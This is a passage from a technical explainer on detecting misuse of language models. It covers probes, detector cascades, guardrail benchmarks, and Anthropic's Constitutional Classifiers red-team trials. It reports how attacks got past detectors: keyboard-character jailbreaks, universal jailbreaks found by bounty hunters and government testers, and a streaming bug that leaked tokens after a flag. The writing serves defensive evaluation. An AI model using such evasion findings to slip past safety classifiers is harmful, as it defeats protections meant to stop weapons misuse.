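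### When a limit proves nothing

In Messoudi and Mansar's test sets, between 44% and 67% of the items belonged to the category the detector was meant to catch. Harm is rare in live traffic, so the false omission rate is low even without a detector. The next table compares letting everything through to using the detector from the opening example, which has 95% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate.

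| Base rate | False omission rate with no detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.05% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.0005% |

If 1 in 10,000 items is harmful, a company that lets everything through has a harmful share of 0.01% among passed items, which is 500 times below a 5% limit. Requiring about 90% recall would mean lowering the limit to 0.001%. Messoudi and Mansar give a formula for the smallest sample that can support such a limit. At 90% confidence, a 5% limit requires at least 45 passed items, none of them harmful, while a 0.001% limit requires about 230,000. A limit on the miss rate, the share of harmful items that pass, avoids this problem because the miss rate does not depend on how common harm is, though it does depend on which attacks the company tests.

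### When attacks change

Every guarantee described so far assumes that future attacks resemble the calibration set. Suppose a threshold has a 5% miss rate on known attacks, and a tenth of attackers then switch to a new method that the detector always misses. The miss rate rises to 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100% = 14.5%. If a company knows how much more common each kind of attack has become, it can give the matching calibration examples more weight, as *Conformal Risk Control* explains. This can't correct for a new method if the calibration set contains no examples of it.

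*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) tested whether such guarantees hold when thresholds set on one dataset are applied to another, for tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text. All 16 dataset pairs were hard cases, in which the model's error rate without filtering was above the limit. With the thresholds applied, the error rate still exceeded the limit in 14 of them. Detecting attacks is a different task, but its data may shift more because attackers have a reason to change their methods.

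Attackers can also try repeatedly, and the guarantee covers only single attempts. In a test of the prompt-rewriting method, an attacker could try up to 100 variations on each of 30 attacks. At most 7% of the 30 attacks ever got through the method's strictest instructions, compared with 80% for two ordinary methods of improving prompts. That is encouraging, but 2 successes in 30 are compatible with a true rate of almost 20%, and the strictest instructions also blocked 42% of harmless inputs.

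It is hard to check how closely a test set resembles real attacks. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to use instead.

Another approach is to keep adjusting the threshold as errors are found. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses such a method to control the long-run average risk without assuming that future data resemble the past. In Kotte's tests, a similar method cut violations from 60% to 4% when the data changed gradually, but it failed on the same 14 pairs as the fixed thresholds when the change was sudden. These methods also require feedback on which decisions were wrong. A chatbot company learns about a miss only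 if an auditor finds it or somebody reports the harm, so the threshold may stay too high while a new attack goes unnoticed.

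## Benchmark experiments on cheap and expensive detectors

A cascade saves money safely only if its first detector is cheap and misses few harmful cases. Since 2025, AI companies and academic groups have tested how well real detectors meet both conditions, mostly on labelled harmful and harmless text rather than live traffic. In most of these experiments, the cheap detector is a probe.

### How a probe works

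A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations, and updates the list in every layer. To train a probe, researchers run the model on thousands of texts labelled harmful or harmless and save the activations from one layer. They then choose a weight for each number so that the weighted sum tends to be high for harmful texts and low for harmless ones. The guarded model stays unchanged. If h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant, then

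score = σ(w · h + b),

where σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

The probe takes almost no extra computation because the guarded model has to compute the activations anyway, whereas a separate language model would have to process the whole text again. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built for Beam, a Reflection AI model. Beam has 5,120 activations per token in each layer, so the simple probe above would need 5,120 multiplications per token. The paper's more elaborate probe has about 350,000 parameters, compared with the roughly 23 billion that Beam uses for each token.

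The delay is still noticeable on a busy service. Alfano and colleagues tested Beam with 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on one of its four chips and holding back each token until the probe had scored it. Output fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Adding a fifth chip for the probe reduced the loss to 0.6%.

The formula gives each token a score, and the system has to combine these into one score for the prompt. In the Anthropic study *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) tried a plain average over all tokens and a running average. The running average gives half the weight to the newest token and half to everything before it, and the prompt's score is the highest value reached. Suppose a prompt of 10,000 tokens contains a 20-token request for a weapon recipe,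 and the probe scores those tokens 0.9 and all the others 0.01. The plain average is about 0.012, while the running average peaks at about 0.9.

### Probes compared with separate language models

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained their detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. The test included about 6,500 harmful prompts, 2,500 of them from red-teamers. For comparison, they trained separate detectors of several sizes from the same family as the guarded model. Anthropic keeps its models' architecture secret, so the compute estimates for methods that reuse the guarded model are illustrative.

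| Detector | Cost relative to the guarded model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probe with plain average | 0.1% | worse than a separate model costing 0.6% |
| Probe with running average | 0.1% | between separate models costing 2% and 9% |
| Guarded model with its last layer retrained | 4.25% | similar to a separate model costing 25% |

The better probe therefore at least matched a separate detector about 2% of the guarded model's size, at a fraction of that detector's cost.

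In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tried to detect a broader category of conversations, those in which the model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They trained probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on six other datasets, which included doctors' notes and red-team prompts. With Llama-3.3-70B as the guarded model, the probes reached an average area under the ROC curve (AUROC) above 0.91. They performed comparably to separate models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and used about a millionth of the computation.

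At a false positive rate of 1%, however, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model 55%. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that probes were too inaccurate to use alone where a false positive directly affects a user. A single word could cause a false positive. One probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not the same question without the word "emergency".

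Probes have since improved, at least at detecting cyberattacks. The probe for Beam keeps a memory of earlier text, and its training data contained over a million labelled passages from long sessions, most of them with AI agents. Alfano and colleagues compared it with Kimi K3, a large general model that read each passage along with a written policy. They set both detectors' thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. In the test set, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. But the probe flagged more of the harmless passages, 10.8% compared with 7.2%, so part of its lead came from a looser threshold.

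The gap is smaller for whole sessions, where one flag anywhere in the session counts as a catch. The strict setting below allows flags in 1% of harmless validation sessions, and the loose setting allows them in 5%.

| Setting | Detector | Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Probe | 80.2% | 0.98% |
| Strict | Kimi K3 | 64.9% | 1.22% |
| Loose | Probe | 94.1% | 5.44% |
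| Loose | Kimi K3 | 92.6% | 5.85% |

The probe's advantage is thus largest when the company tolerates few false positives or wants to interrupt only the harmful part of a session. The probe did less well on isolated requests. On 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless requests from CyberSecEval, a public test set, the probe caught 67.6% of the harmful requests at the strict setting and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ones. Kimi K3 caught 57.6% and wrongly flagged 0.13%, a single request. At low false positive rates generally, all three language models in the study beat the probe on this test.

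The comparison also favours the probe in one respect, because it was trained on labelled attacks, while the language models had only a written policy and one attempt per passage. The comparison doesn't show that activations contain information that is missing from the text. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained some monitors on a model's activations from the original conversation, and others on its activations from three kinds of altered copy. The original activations gave the best results, but the best alternative was always within 0.014 AUROC, which suggests that the main advantage of probes is that they need little extra compute.

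### Long prompts

A probe that works on short prompts can fail on long ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code. The probe they selected calculates a weighted average for every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest. The table compares it with the two older designs and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model asked to classify the prompts.

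| Test | Plain average | Running average | Ten-token windows | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short harmless prompts flagged | 1.05% | 1.01% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Long harmless prompts flagged | 0.5% | 13.55% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 11.37% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.13% | 1.73% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.32% | 5.41% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
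| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.56% | 14.15% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The plain average missed nearly every long attack, as expected from the arithmetic above. The running average caught them but flagged more than an eighth of long harmless prompts, probably because the highest of 900,000 values is often high by chance. Ten-token windows avoided both failures but missed over a quarter of the attacks that unfolded over several turns and an even larger share of those rewritten as stories. Training on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute.

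### Adding an expensive second detector

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues built a cascade in which a first detector treats low-scoring inputs as harmless and sends the rest to a full-size model trained as a detector. The cascade cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy, whether the first detector was the running-average probe or the retrained last layer. At some thresholds it was slightly more accurate than the large model alone. They think the two detectors made different mistakes, so the first removed many more of the large model's false positives than its correct flags.

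McKenzie and colleagues instead escalated the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, and averaged the two detectors' scores for those. Escalating 40% of the conversations to a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters was as accurate as running that model alone on all of them. The strongest language model in the study was more accurate alone than in any cascade, but the best cascades came close with much less compute.

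The cascade for Gemini has two thresholds. It passes prompts that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It had a lower weighted error than running Flash on every prompt, at about one fiftieth of the cost. The confidence intervals are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence for the saving is much stronger than for the gain in accuracy. Flash also did better as the second detector than the larger, more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of spending.

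Kramár and colleagues chose their probes' thresholds by giving the false positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the miss rate. Because the weights apply to rates, and harmless prompts far outnumber attacks, a single miss still counts for more than a single needless intervention. One miss counts as much as about 1,000 needless interventions if 1 in 10,000 prompts is an attack, and as much as about 10 if 1 in 100 is.

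### Escalating where the second detector helps

All three cascades choose what to escalate from the first detector's score alone, which Jitkrittum and colleagues showed can waste second checks. Calibrate-Then-Delegate, the method of Pona and colleagues, trains another probe to predict where a second check would help. It estimates the delegation value of an input:

delegation value = (probability the expert gives the correct label) − (probability the first probe gives the correct label).

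The expert is the expensive second detector. In one example, the input was a radiologist's report on a wrist, which the test set labels low-stakes. The first detector, a probe, gave it a 5% chance of being high-stakes, and the expert gave it almost 100%. The delegation value is therefore about 0 − 0.95 = −0.95, and calling the expert would turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In another example, a user asked how to damage somebody's car. The probe scored this as very likely low-stakes and the expert scored it as very likely high-stakes, so the delegation value was close to 1. Escalating the input with the probe score closest to the median was wrong in both cases, because it sent the wrist report to the expert and not the car question.

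The method has five steps:

1. Run the first probe and the expert on labelled examples and calculate each example's delegation value.
2. Train the second probe to predict that value from the guarded model's activations, since the correct label is unknown in live use.
3. Try a range of thresholds for the predicted value, and discard any threshold that another one matches or beats on both accuracy and number of expert calls.
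4. Apply Learn then Test to fresh examples to find the thresholds that keep expert calls within budget.
5. Choose the most accurate of these.

In use, the system calls the expert whenever the predicted value exceeds the threshold, and replaces the probe's score with the expert's. It can route each input as it arrives, whereas McKenzie and colleagues' method needs a whole batch to find the median.

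Pona and colleagues tested Calibrate-Then-Delegate on four of the same high-stakes datasets, with probes on a small Llama model and the much larger Gemma-3-27B as the expert. When at most 35% of inputs could go to the expert, the method beat escalation around the median by 4.0 percentage points of AUROC and 2.8 points of accuracy. Most of this gain came from choosing better inputs, since ranking by predicted value still gained 3.8 points of AUROC and 2.8 points of accuracy when the number of calls per batch was fixed.

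Calibrate-Then-Delegate was also tested with an expert that was worse than the probe on average in all four datasets. With such an expert, a method that must use its full quota of calls does more harm as the quota grows, until at 100% it repeats the expert's answers. Calibrate-Then-Delegate identified the minority of inputs on which the weak expert was better, and sent it only about 35% of inputs even when allowed to send 80%. At a 35% budget, it beat escalation around the median by 4.4 points of AUROC and 6.6 points of accuracy. A company that budgets for expert calls should therefore set a maximum and let the system use fewer.

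The method can also work the other way round, guaranteeing accuracy and then minimising calls. With a target of at least 80% accuracy and 90% confidence, it missed the accuracy target in 5.6% of 500 random splits of the data. Choosing a threshold that looked accurate enough without a statistical test missed it in 43.6%. However, with the test, no threshold qualified in about a third of the splits, and in the others 45% of inputs went to the expert on average, compared with 21% without the test.

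A corrected false positive and a corrected miss count equally toward delegation value. A company that considers a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false positive would have to weight the values accordingly before training the second probe.

### Specialised guardrails and general models

A business that rents a model from another company usually can't read its activations, so it has to use a detector that reads text. It can buy or download a specialised one, often called a guardrail, or ask a general model whether a prompt is harmful. In 2025 general models looked clearly better. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) introduced the BELLS benchmark, on which two specialised products, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, caught none of the plainly worded questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while GPT-4 caught all of them. Some products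 had learned to recognise the wording of jailbreaks instead of harm. According to a blog post about the tests, also titled *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, they flagged even a request for a hot chocolate recipe if it came in a jailbreak template.

A larger successor, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), has superseded this result. It tested 33 detectors from 17 developers and found that the better type of detector depends on the task. The table shows some of the leading systems. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in a text to hijack the model that reads it.

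| Task | Detector | Type | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Harmful prompts | gpt-oss-120b | general | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| Jailbreaks | GPT-5.4 | general | 86.4% | 12.5% |
| Prompt injection | PIGuard | specialised | 92.1% | 0.3% |

Specialised and general models were about equally accurate on plainly harmful prompts, but the specialised detector was faster, at 0.19 seconds per prompt compared with 0.72. General models had a better balance of errors on jailbreaks. No general model caught more than 69.2% of prompt injections, but the researchers had asked those models to look for harm, which an injected instruction may not contain.

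The false positive rates for jailbreaks come largely from harmless requests in jailbreak wording. Few ordinary users write such requests, so Lakera Guard would not block four-fifths of ordinary users. Newer and larger general models mostly had lower false positive rates but no better recall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 14.4% of the harmless requests and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 25.6%, while both caught about 77% of jailbreaks. The old trick of drawing the harmful words in keyboard characters still defeated almost every detector, and the median detector caught 11.6% of these jailbreaks.

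Benchmark results can also depend on which model wrote the test prompts. In an early run, a small Mistral model caught about 97% of harmful prompts, suspiciously more than any other system, and another Mistral model had written the synthetic ones. After Waibl and colleagues had a different model paraphrase the synthetic prompts, the small model's detection rate fell to 94%, and no other detector's score changed much.

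### What half-harmful test sets hide

Test sets contain a far higher proportion of harm than a chatbot's traffic. Half of the items in McKenzie and colleagues' test sets are high-stakes, and Pona and colleagues used the same collections. About 45% of the test sessions for the Beam probe contain harm, and the main prompt set in BELLS-O has 1,100 harmful prompts and 300 harmless ones. Precision measured on these sets is therefore far higher than it would be in live use.

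McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had 43% recall at a 1% false positive rate. On 10,000 test items, half of them harmful, it would raise 2,150 correct flags and 50 false ones, a precision of about 98%. On 1,000,000 exchanges with a base rate of 1 in 10,000, it would raise 43 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, a precision of 0.43%. High-stakes conversations are surely more common than 1 in 10,000, so the second calculation shows what the same error rates would mean for a rarer harm. The newer probes do better, but their precision at this base rate would still be low.

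| Probe | Recall | False positive rate | Precision if half is harmful | Precision if 1 in 10,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | 43% | 1% | 98% | 0.43% |
| Alfano and colleagues, strict setting | 80.2% | 0.98% | 99% | 0.81% |
| Kramár and colleagues, short prompts | 91.4% | 0.7% | 99% | 1.3% |

A perfect score on harmless prompts may also be uninformative if there are few of them. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts in BELLS-O, but by the rule of three this shows only that its false positive rate is probably below 1%. The test is too small to distinguish an excellent detector from one as imprecise as those in the table.

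A design can also do well on a balanced test and fail in live traffic. When half of the items are harmful, the median score lies near the border between harmful and harmless items, so the items around it are the hard cases. When 1 in 10,000 is harmful, the median is the score of a typical harmless exchange. A cascade that escalated the middle 10% of scores would then send ordinary conversations to the expert and leave the most suspicious ones to the probe. Calibrate-Then-Delegate does not rely on the median, but its accuracy guarantee would be weak at that base rate, because a detector that never flagged anything would also meet it.

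The false positive rate depends on what harmless users are doing, so putting a realistic base rate into the formula does not fully solve the problem. At the loose setting, the Beam probe flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions, 6.9% of harmless sessions in the deployment data, and about 19% of harmless sessions from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. The last figure comes from a small sample, but the rates differ too much to be chance, so a company has to measure the rate on its own traffic.

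Recall also depends on what attackers do, and none of the probe studies let attackers practise against the finished detector. The red-team prompts in the Anthropic study came from attacks on other safeguards. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that Gray Swan's automated attacker had made on Beam without the probe. With the probe, the share of attempts that succeeded unflagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, but for 16 of the 88 harmful goals at least one successful attack went unflagged. An attacker who could see which attempts were flagged would have reason to copy the ones that were not.

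## Red-team and production trials of Constitutional Classifiers

To find out what successive versions of its Constitutional Classifiers missed, Anthropic offered people money to attack the finished detectors and let them adjust their attacks as they went. It also measured how much traffic each version refused and how much computing it used.

### The 2025 system

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built the first detectors, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate example requests and answers for each kind. They translated, reworded and disguised many of the examples, then trained one detector to check users' inputs and another to check the model's answers.

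The first prototype had thresholds so strict that it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for an attack that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the relevant detail of an unguarded model's answer. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 attacks, none of which got all ten answers. However, blocking attacks is much easier when a system can also refuse nearly half of other users' requests.

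An improved version covering the same weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic. The researchers tested it on a sample of the attacks used against the prototype. Fewer succeeded than had against the prototype, but the attackers had not designed them to beat the new version.

The 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals and the 23.7% increase in computing come from another version, which covered only chemical weapons and which the researchers tested on automated attacks. The low refusal rate therefore comes from a different system than the one people spent thousands of hours attacking.

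| Version | Weapons covered | Refusals | Attacks used in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | all four kinds | about 44% of traffic | 183 people, adapting as they went |
| Improved version | all four kinds | about 1.74% of traffic | sample of attacks on the prototype |
| Narrow version | chemical only | 0.38 points above the unguarded model | 10,000 automated attacks |

An increase of 0.38 percentage points is about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic described the increase as not statistically significant, but it could still be real. If the estimate is right, the narrow version would refuse 3,800 more conversations per million.

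Those refusals mainly affect people who ask about chemistry. In 1,000 harmless chemistry conversations, the model itself refused 3.6% and the detectors blocked another 3.4%. The detectors also blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam benchmark, and 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level one. Sharma and colleagues found that larger detectors generally made fewer of these mistakes while stopping the same share of attacks.

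A detector that checks an answer as the model writes it can also flag the answer too late. In a test on 10,000 complete answers to attacks, the system blocked 96.7%, but in 117 of those cases the user would have seen harmful information before the block. Counting these late blocks as failures raises the failure rate from 3.3% to about 4.5%.

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to make a model guarded by Constitutional Classifiers answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people took part in over 300,000 chats. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did after that, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

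Three conditions made the task easier than a real attack. Participants could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the detectors unchanged all week and didn't investigate users who kept triggering them.

### Calibrating on WildChat

Comparing how well detectors stop attacks is fair only if they refuse a similar share of ordinary requests. For the narrow version, Sharma and colleagues limited false positives on three sets of requests. Refusals could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations and 5 points on OR-Bench, a test of needless refusals, and could not exceed 5% on single-turn WildChat queries. Within those limits, they chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks, which is similar to the Neyman-Pearson method.

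For the next generation, Cunningham and colleagues used a single, stricter target, the 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat.

Zhao, Ren and colleagues collected these conversations, about a million in all, for *WildChat* (2024). From April 2023 to May 2024 they offered free access to OpenAI's models to anyone who agreed to have their chats published. Users didn't need an account. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that this may have attracted people who wanted to push the models towards explicit or prohibited content, and cites research showing that heavy users dominate the collection.

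WildChat's contents also differ from what a company like Anthropic probably sees today. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, Zhao and colleagues classified 62% of the requests as help with writing and only 7% as coding. At least one of two moderation tools flagged 10.46% of user messages as toxic. Most of the toxic messages were sexual, and a weapons detector should ignore those. But some users may have asked for help with weapons, so a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat is an upper limit on the false positive rate there.

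Refusal rates on WildChat only roughly predict refusal rates in live traffic. Two of Cunningham and colleagues' systems with the same 0.1% target refused 0.073% and 0.038% of live traffic. The systems guarded different models at different times, so their users may have differed as well as their detectors. A company that has promised a particular refusal rate still has to measure it on its own service.

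### Four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues presented their work at the ICLR conference in 2026. They compared four systems, all covering the same four kinds of weapons:

- The last-generation system has separate detectors for the user's input and the model's answer.
- The exchange system has one detector, which reads the answer together with the input.
- The two-stage cascade has a small exchange detector followed by a larger one.
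- The production system replaces the small detector with a probe, and combines the probe's score with the larger detector's.

In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Compute is relative to the last-generation system.

| System | Relative compute | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Production refusals |
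|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Production | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The exchange system, which reads the input and answer together, roughly halved both the vulnerability rate and the refusals, but needed 50% more compute. The cascade kept both improvements with less than a fifth of the exchange system's compute. The production system needed only an eighth of the cascade's compute.

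However, the production system refuses more exchanges than the two systems before it, including about 140 more per million than the cascade. Those extra refusals, rather than better discrimination, may explain part of its lower vulnerability rate. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would have to attack both systems with their thresholds set to produce the same refusal rate on live traffic.

### How the production system scores an exchange

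The probe has to score an answer while the model is still writing it, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. Many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving those openings a low score.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight in training to the places where the probe most strongly predicted harm. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not trigger it. Each change reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and using both reduced it most.

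For the roughly 5.5% of traffic that the probe escalates, the system calculates

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × second detector's score.

Both scores are log-odds, so 0 means a 50% chance of harm and positive scores mean a higher chance. If the probe estimates a 90% chance of harm (a score of about 2.2) and the second detector estimates 30% (about −0.85), the final score is about 0.83, or 70%. The second detector can therefore lower a high probe score without cancelling it out.

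Averaging helps most when detectors make different mistakes, and the researchers found some evidence that these two do. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate language model's scores than two language models' scores did with each other. With every system calibrated to 0.1% on WildChat, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe alone, almost matching the larger detector. Combining the two worked better than using either alone.

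The researchers chose the weights for this comparison using the same attacks they used to measure success, which makes the combination look somewhat better than it is. Equal weights worked almost as well, so the bias is probably small. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the larger detector, which is a reason not to refuse requests based on the probe alone.

### Where the savings came from

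In the two-stage cascade, the first detector costs about a third as much as the second and escalates about 10% of traffic. If the first check costs 1 unit and the second costs 3, the average cost per exchange is

1 + 0.10 × 3 = 1.3.

The first detector accounts for 1/1.3, or 77%, of the total compute, which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Running the second detector on everything would take 3 units, so cascading should reduce compute by a factor of about 2.3.

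Compute use actually fell by a factor of 5.4 relative to the exchange system. Most of the reduction came from a newer, more efficient second detector, to which the researchers attribute a factor of 3. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade, somewhat less than 2.3, perhaps because the published compute figures and escalation rate are rounded.

The first detector used 77% of the compute, so eliminating every escalation would have saved only 23%. Replacing that detector with a probe removed nearly all of the compute used regardless of escalations. The newer second detector would use about 50 units on the table's scale if it checked everything, so checking 5.5% would use 2.75, reasonably close to the reported 3.5. Almost all the remaining compute goes to escalations, so halving them would now nearly halve the total.

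Anthropic estimates that the production system would add about 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the narrow version in 2025. These percentages also depend on the guarded model, because the same second detector would add a larger percentage to a model that needs less computing.

### Why the older system has two refusal rates

Cunningham and colleagues give two refusal rates for the older generation, 0.38% and 0.073%. The first is Sharma and colleagues' result for their narrow version, which used the older two-detector design. The second is for a new system that Cunningham and colleagues built to the same design, with a broader constitution and the 0.1% WildChat target. The units also differ, because Sharma and colleagues counted conversations and the later figures count queries. A conversation can contain several queries, so the same detector refuses a larger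 share of conversations than of queries.

Anthropic describes the production system's 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system, which is correct if the original rate is 0.38%. The drop is 32% if the baseline is 0.073%. The 32% figure better reflects the new design's improvement, because the same team measured both 0.073% and 0.05% on systems designed to detect the same kinds of harm.

The production refusal rates are flag rates, so they include correct flags as well as false positives. If 1 in 10,000 live exchanges sought help with weapons and the production system caught all of them, its 0.05% refusal rate would mean a false positive rate of 0.04%.

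The 0.05% figure comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. In a shadow deployment, a detector scores live traffic without affecting what users receive. According to an appendix to the paper, however, the refusal rates in the comparison are from each system's first week on production traffic, so the four figures may not cover equal periods.

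A shadow deployment measures would-be refusals without inconveniencing anyone, but it can't show how people respond to a refusal, since nobody receives one. A harmless user might reword the question and trigger the detector again, and an attacker might learn what to avoid. A one-month sample that includes the winter holidays may also have fewer students and researchers than usual.

### How much the attack counts can prove

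The production system's vulnerability rate is about a quarter of the last generation's, but this estimate is based on a single vulnerability. If each query had an independent chance of exposing one, the 95% range for the true rate would be about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries for the production system and 0.010 to 0.032 for the last generation, so the ranges overlap. If the two systems were equally easy to break, a difference this large in the production system's favour would still occur about 15% of the time.

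Stronger evidence supports reading inputs and answers together. The three systems that do this had 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the previous generation. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in their favour about 5% of the time.

The trials also differed in ways that could affect the results. Before testing the cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with marking guides, raised the top reward to $35,000, and shifted the rewards towards attacks that worked on more questions. Better guidance should make vulnerabilities easier to find, but the new questions could have made them easier or harder to find. The systems also guarded different models, whose own safety training may have stopped some attacks. Cunningham and colleagues think the difference in models matters little, because earlier experiments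 found that robustness depended mainly on the detectors.

The comparison between the cascade and the production system is the cleanest, because both used the revised rules, but it is also the least conclusive. The cascade had 5 vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, and the production system had 1 in 198,000. If the two were equally robust, a result at least this favourable to the production system would occur about half the time. The trials therefore show that Anthropic made the safeguard much cheaper without an obvious loss of robustness, but not that the final version is harder to break than the cascade.

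Dividing by queries also means that a participant who sends thousands of slight variations lowers the vulnerability rate without testing the system much more thoroughly. Anthropic counted only queries from users whom the detectors refused more than 5% of the time, which excludes people who used the free access for other purposes but doesn't correct for repetition. An alternative measure is the time taken to find a vulnerability. By the participants' own estimates, the production system's one vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and the exchange system's one universal jailbreak took 100 hours.

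Bounty hunters may also be weaker than the most capable attackers. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. The count of five vulnerabilities doesn't include these jailbreaks.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government testers from the United States and Britain also found universal jailbreaks in versions of the classifiers. One of these jailbreaks led the company to restructure the safeguard. The testers could see the detectors' scores and practise on unguarded models, which most criminals could not. Their results are an outside check on a company that otherwise tests its own product, but Anthropic has not published them as rates, so they cannot be included in the table.

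### From partial answers to real harm

Sharma and colleagues tried to estimate what their prototype's results would mean for someone carrying out a long scientific process. They assumed that every step must succeed, and that each step has a 95% chance of success with a fully detailed answer and 50% with a partial one. Their best red-teamer got detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they gave attackers a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and a 40% chance of a partial one. The chance of completing a step is then

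0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%.

Over 50 steps, an attacker would succeed 7.7% of the time with an unguarded model and about 0.0002% of the time with the safeguard in place, a reduction by a factor of about 36,000. The researchers' own simulation gave a median factor closer to 100,000.

The paper calls the model illustrative and acknowledges that real attackers could recover from some errors. If an attacker can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, the safeguard reduces the attacker's overall chance of success by a factor of only about 13, far less than it would without retries. Small improvements in blocking individual answers therefore matter most for processes in which a failed step is difficult or impossible to repeat.

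### When the detector is sound but the system fails

Some failures are unrelated to a detector's accuracy. During the first bug bounty, a software bug let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output detector had flagged an answer. One submission seemed to be a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced its success to this bug. Cunningham and colleagues later wrote that infrastructure bugs can create effective jailbreaks, and recommended end-to-end testing.

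The December 2025 trial took place during the eleven months in which Anthropic's biological weapons detectors were not running on its contractor platforms. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not consider those platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed that February from "very low" to "low".

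## Experiments on what the intervention does and costs

A correct flag prevents harm only if the intervention works. In the threshold rule, e is the share of the harm that an intervention prevents, and B is the loss it causes a harmless user. One way to measure both is to apply the intervention to every prompt, so that no detector affects the result. Applying it only to flagged prompts then shows how much of the loss to harmless users the detector avoids.

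### Steering every prompt or only suspicious ones

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, made this comparison. Activation steering changes how a model behaves by adding a fixed list of numbers, a vector, to its activations as it writes. Adding a "refusal vector" makes refusals more likely, but it does so for every prompt. Lee and colleagues therefore added a detector:

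1. They ran the model on 4,050 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones, and extracted the direction that best separated the two sets of activations. This is the condition vector, c.
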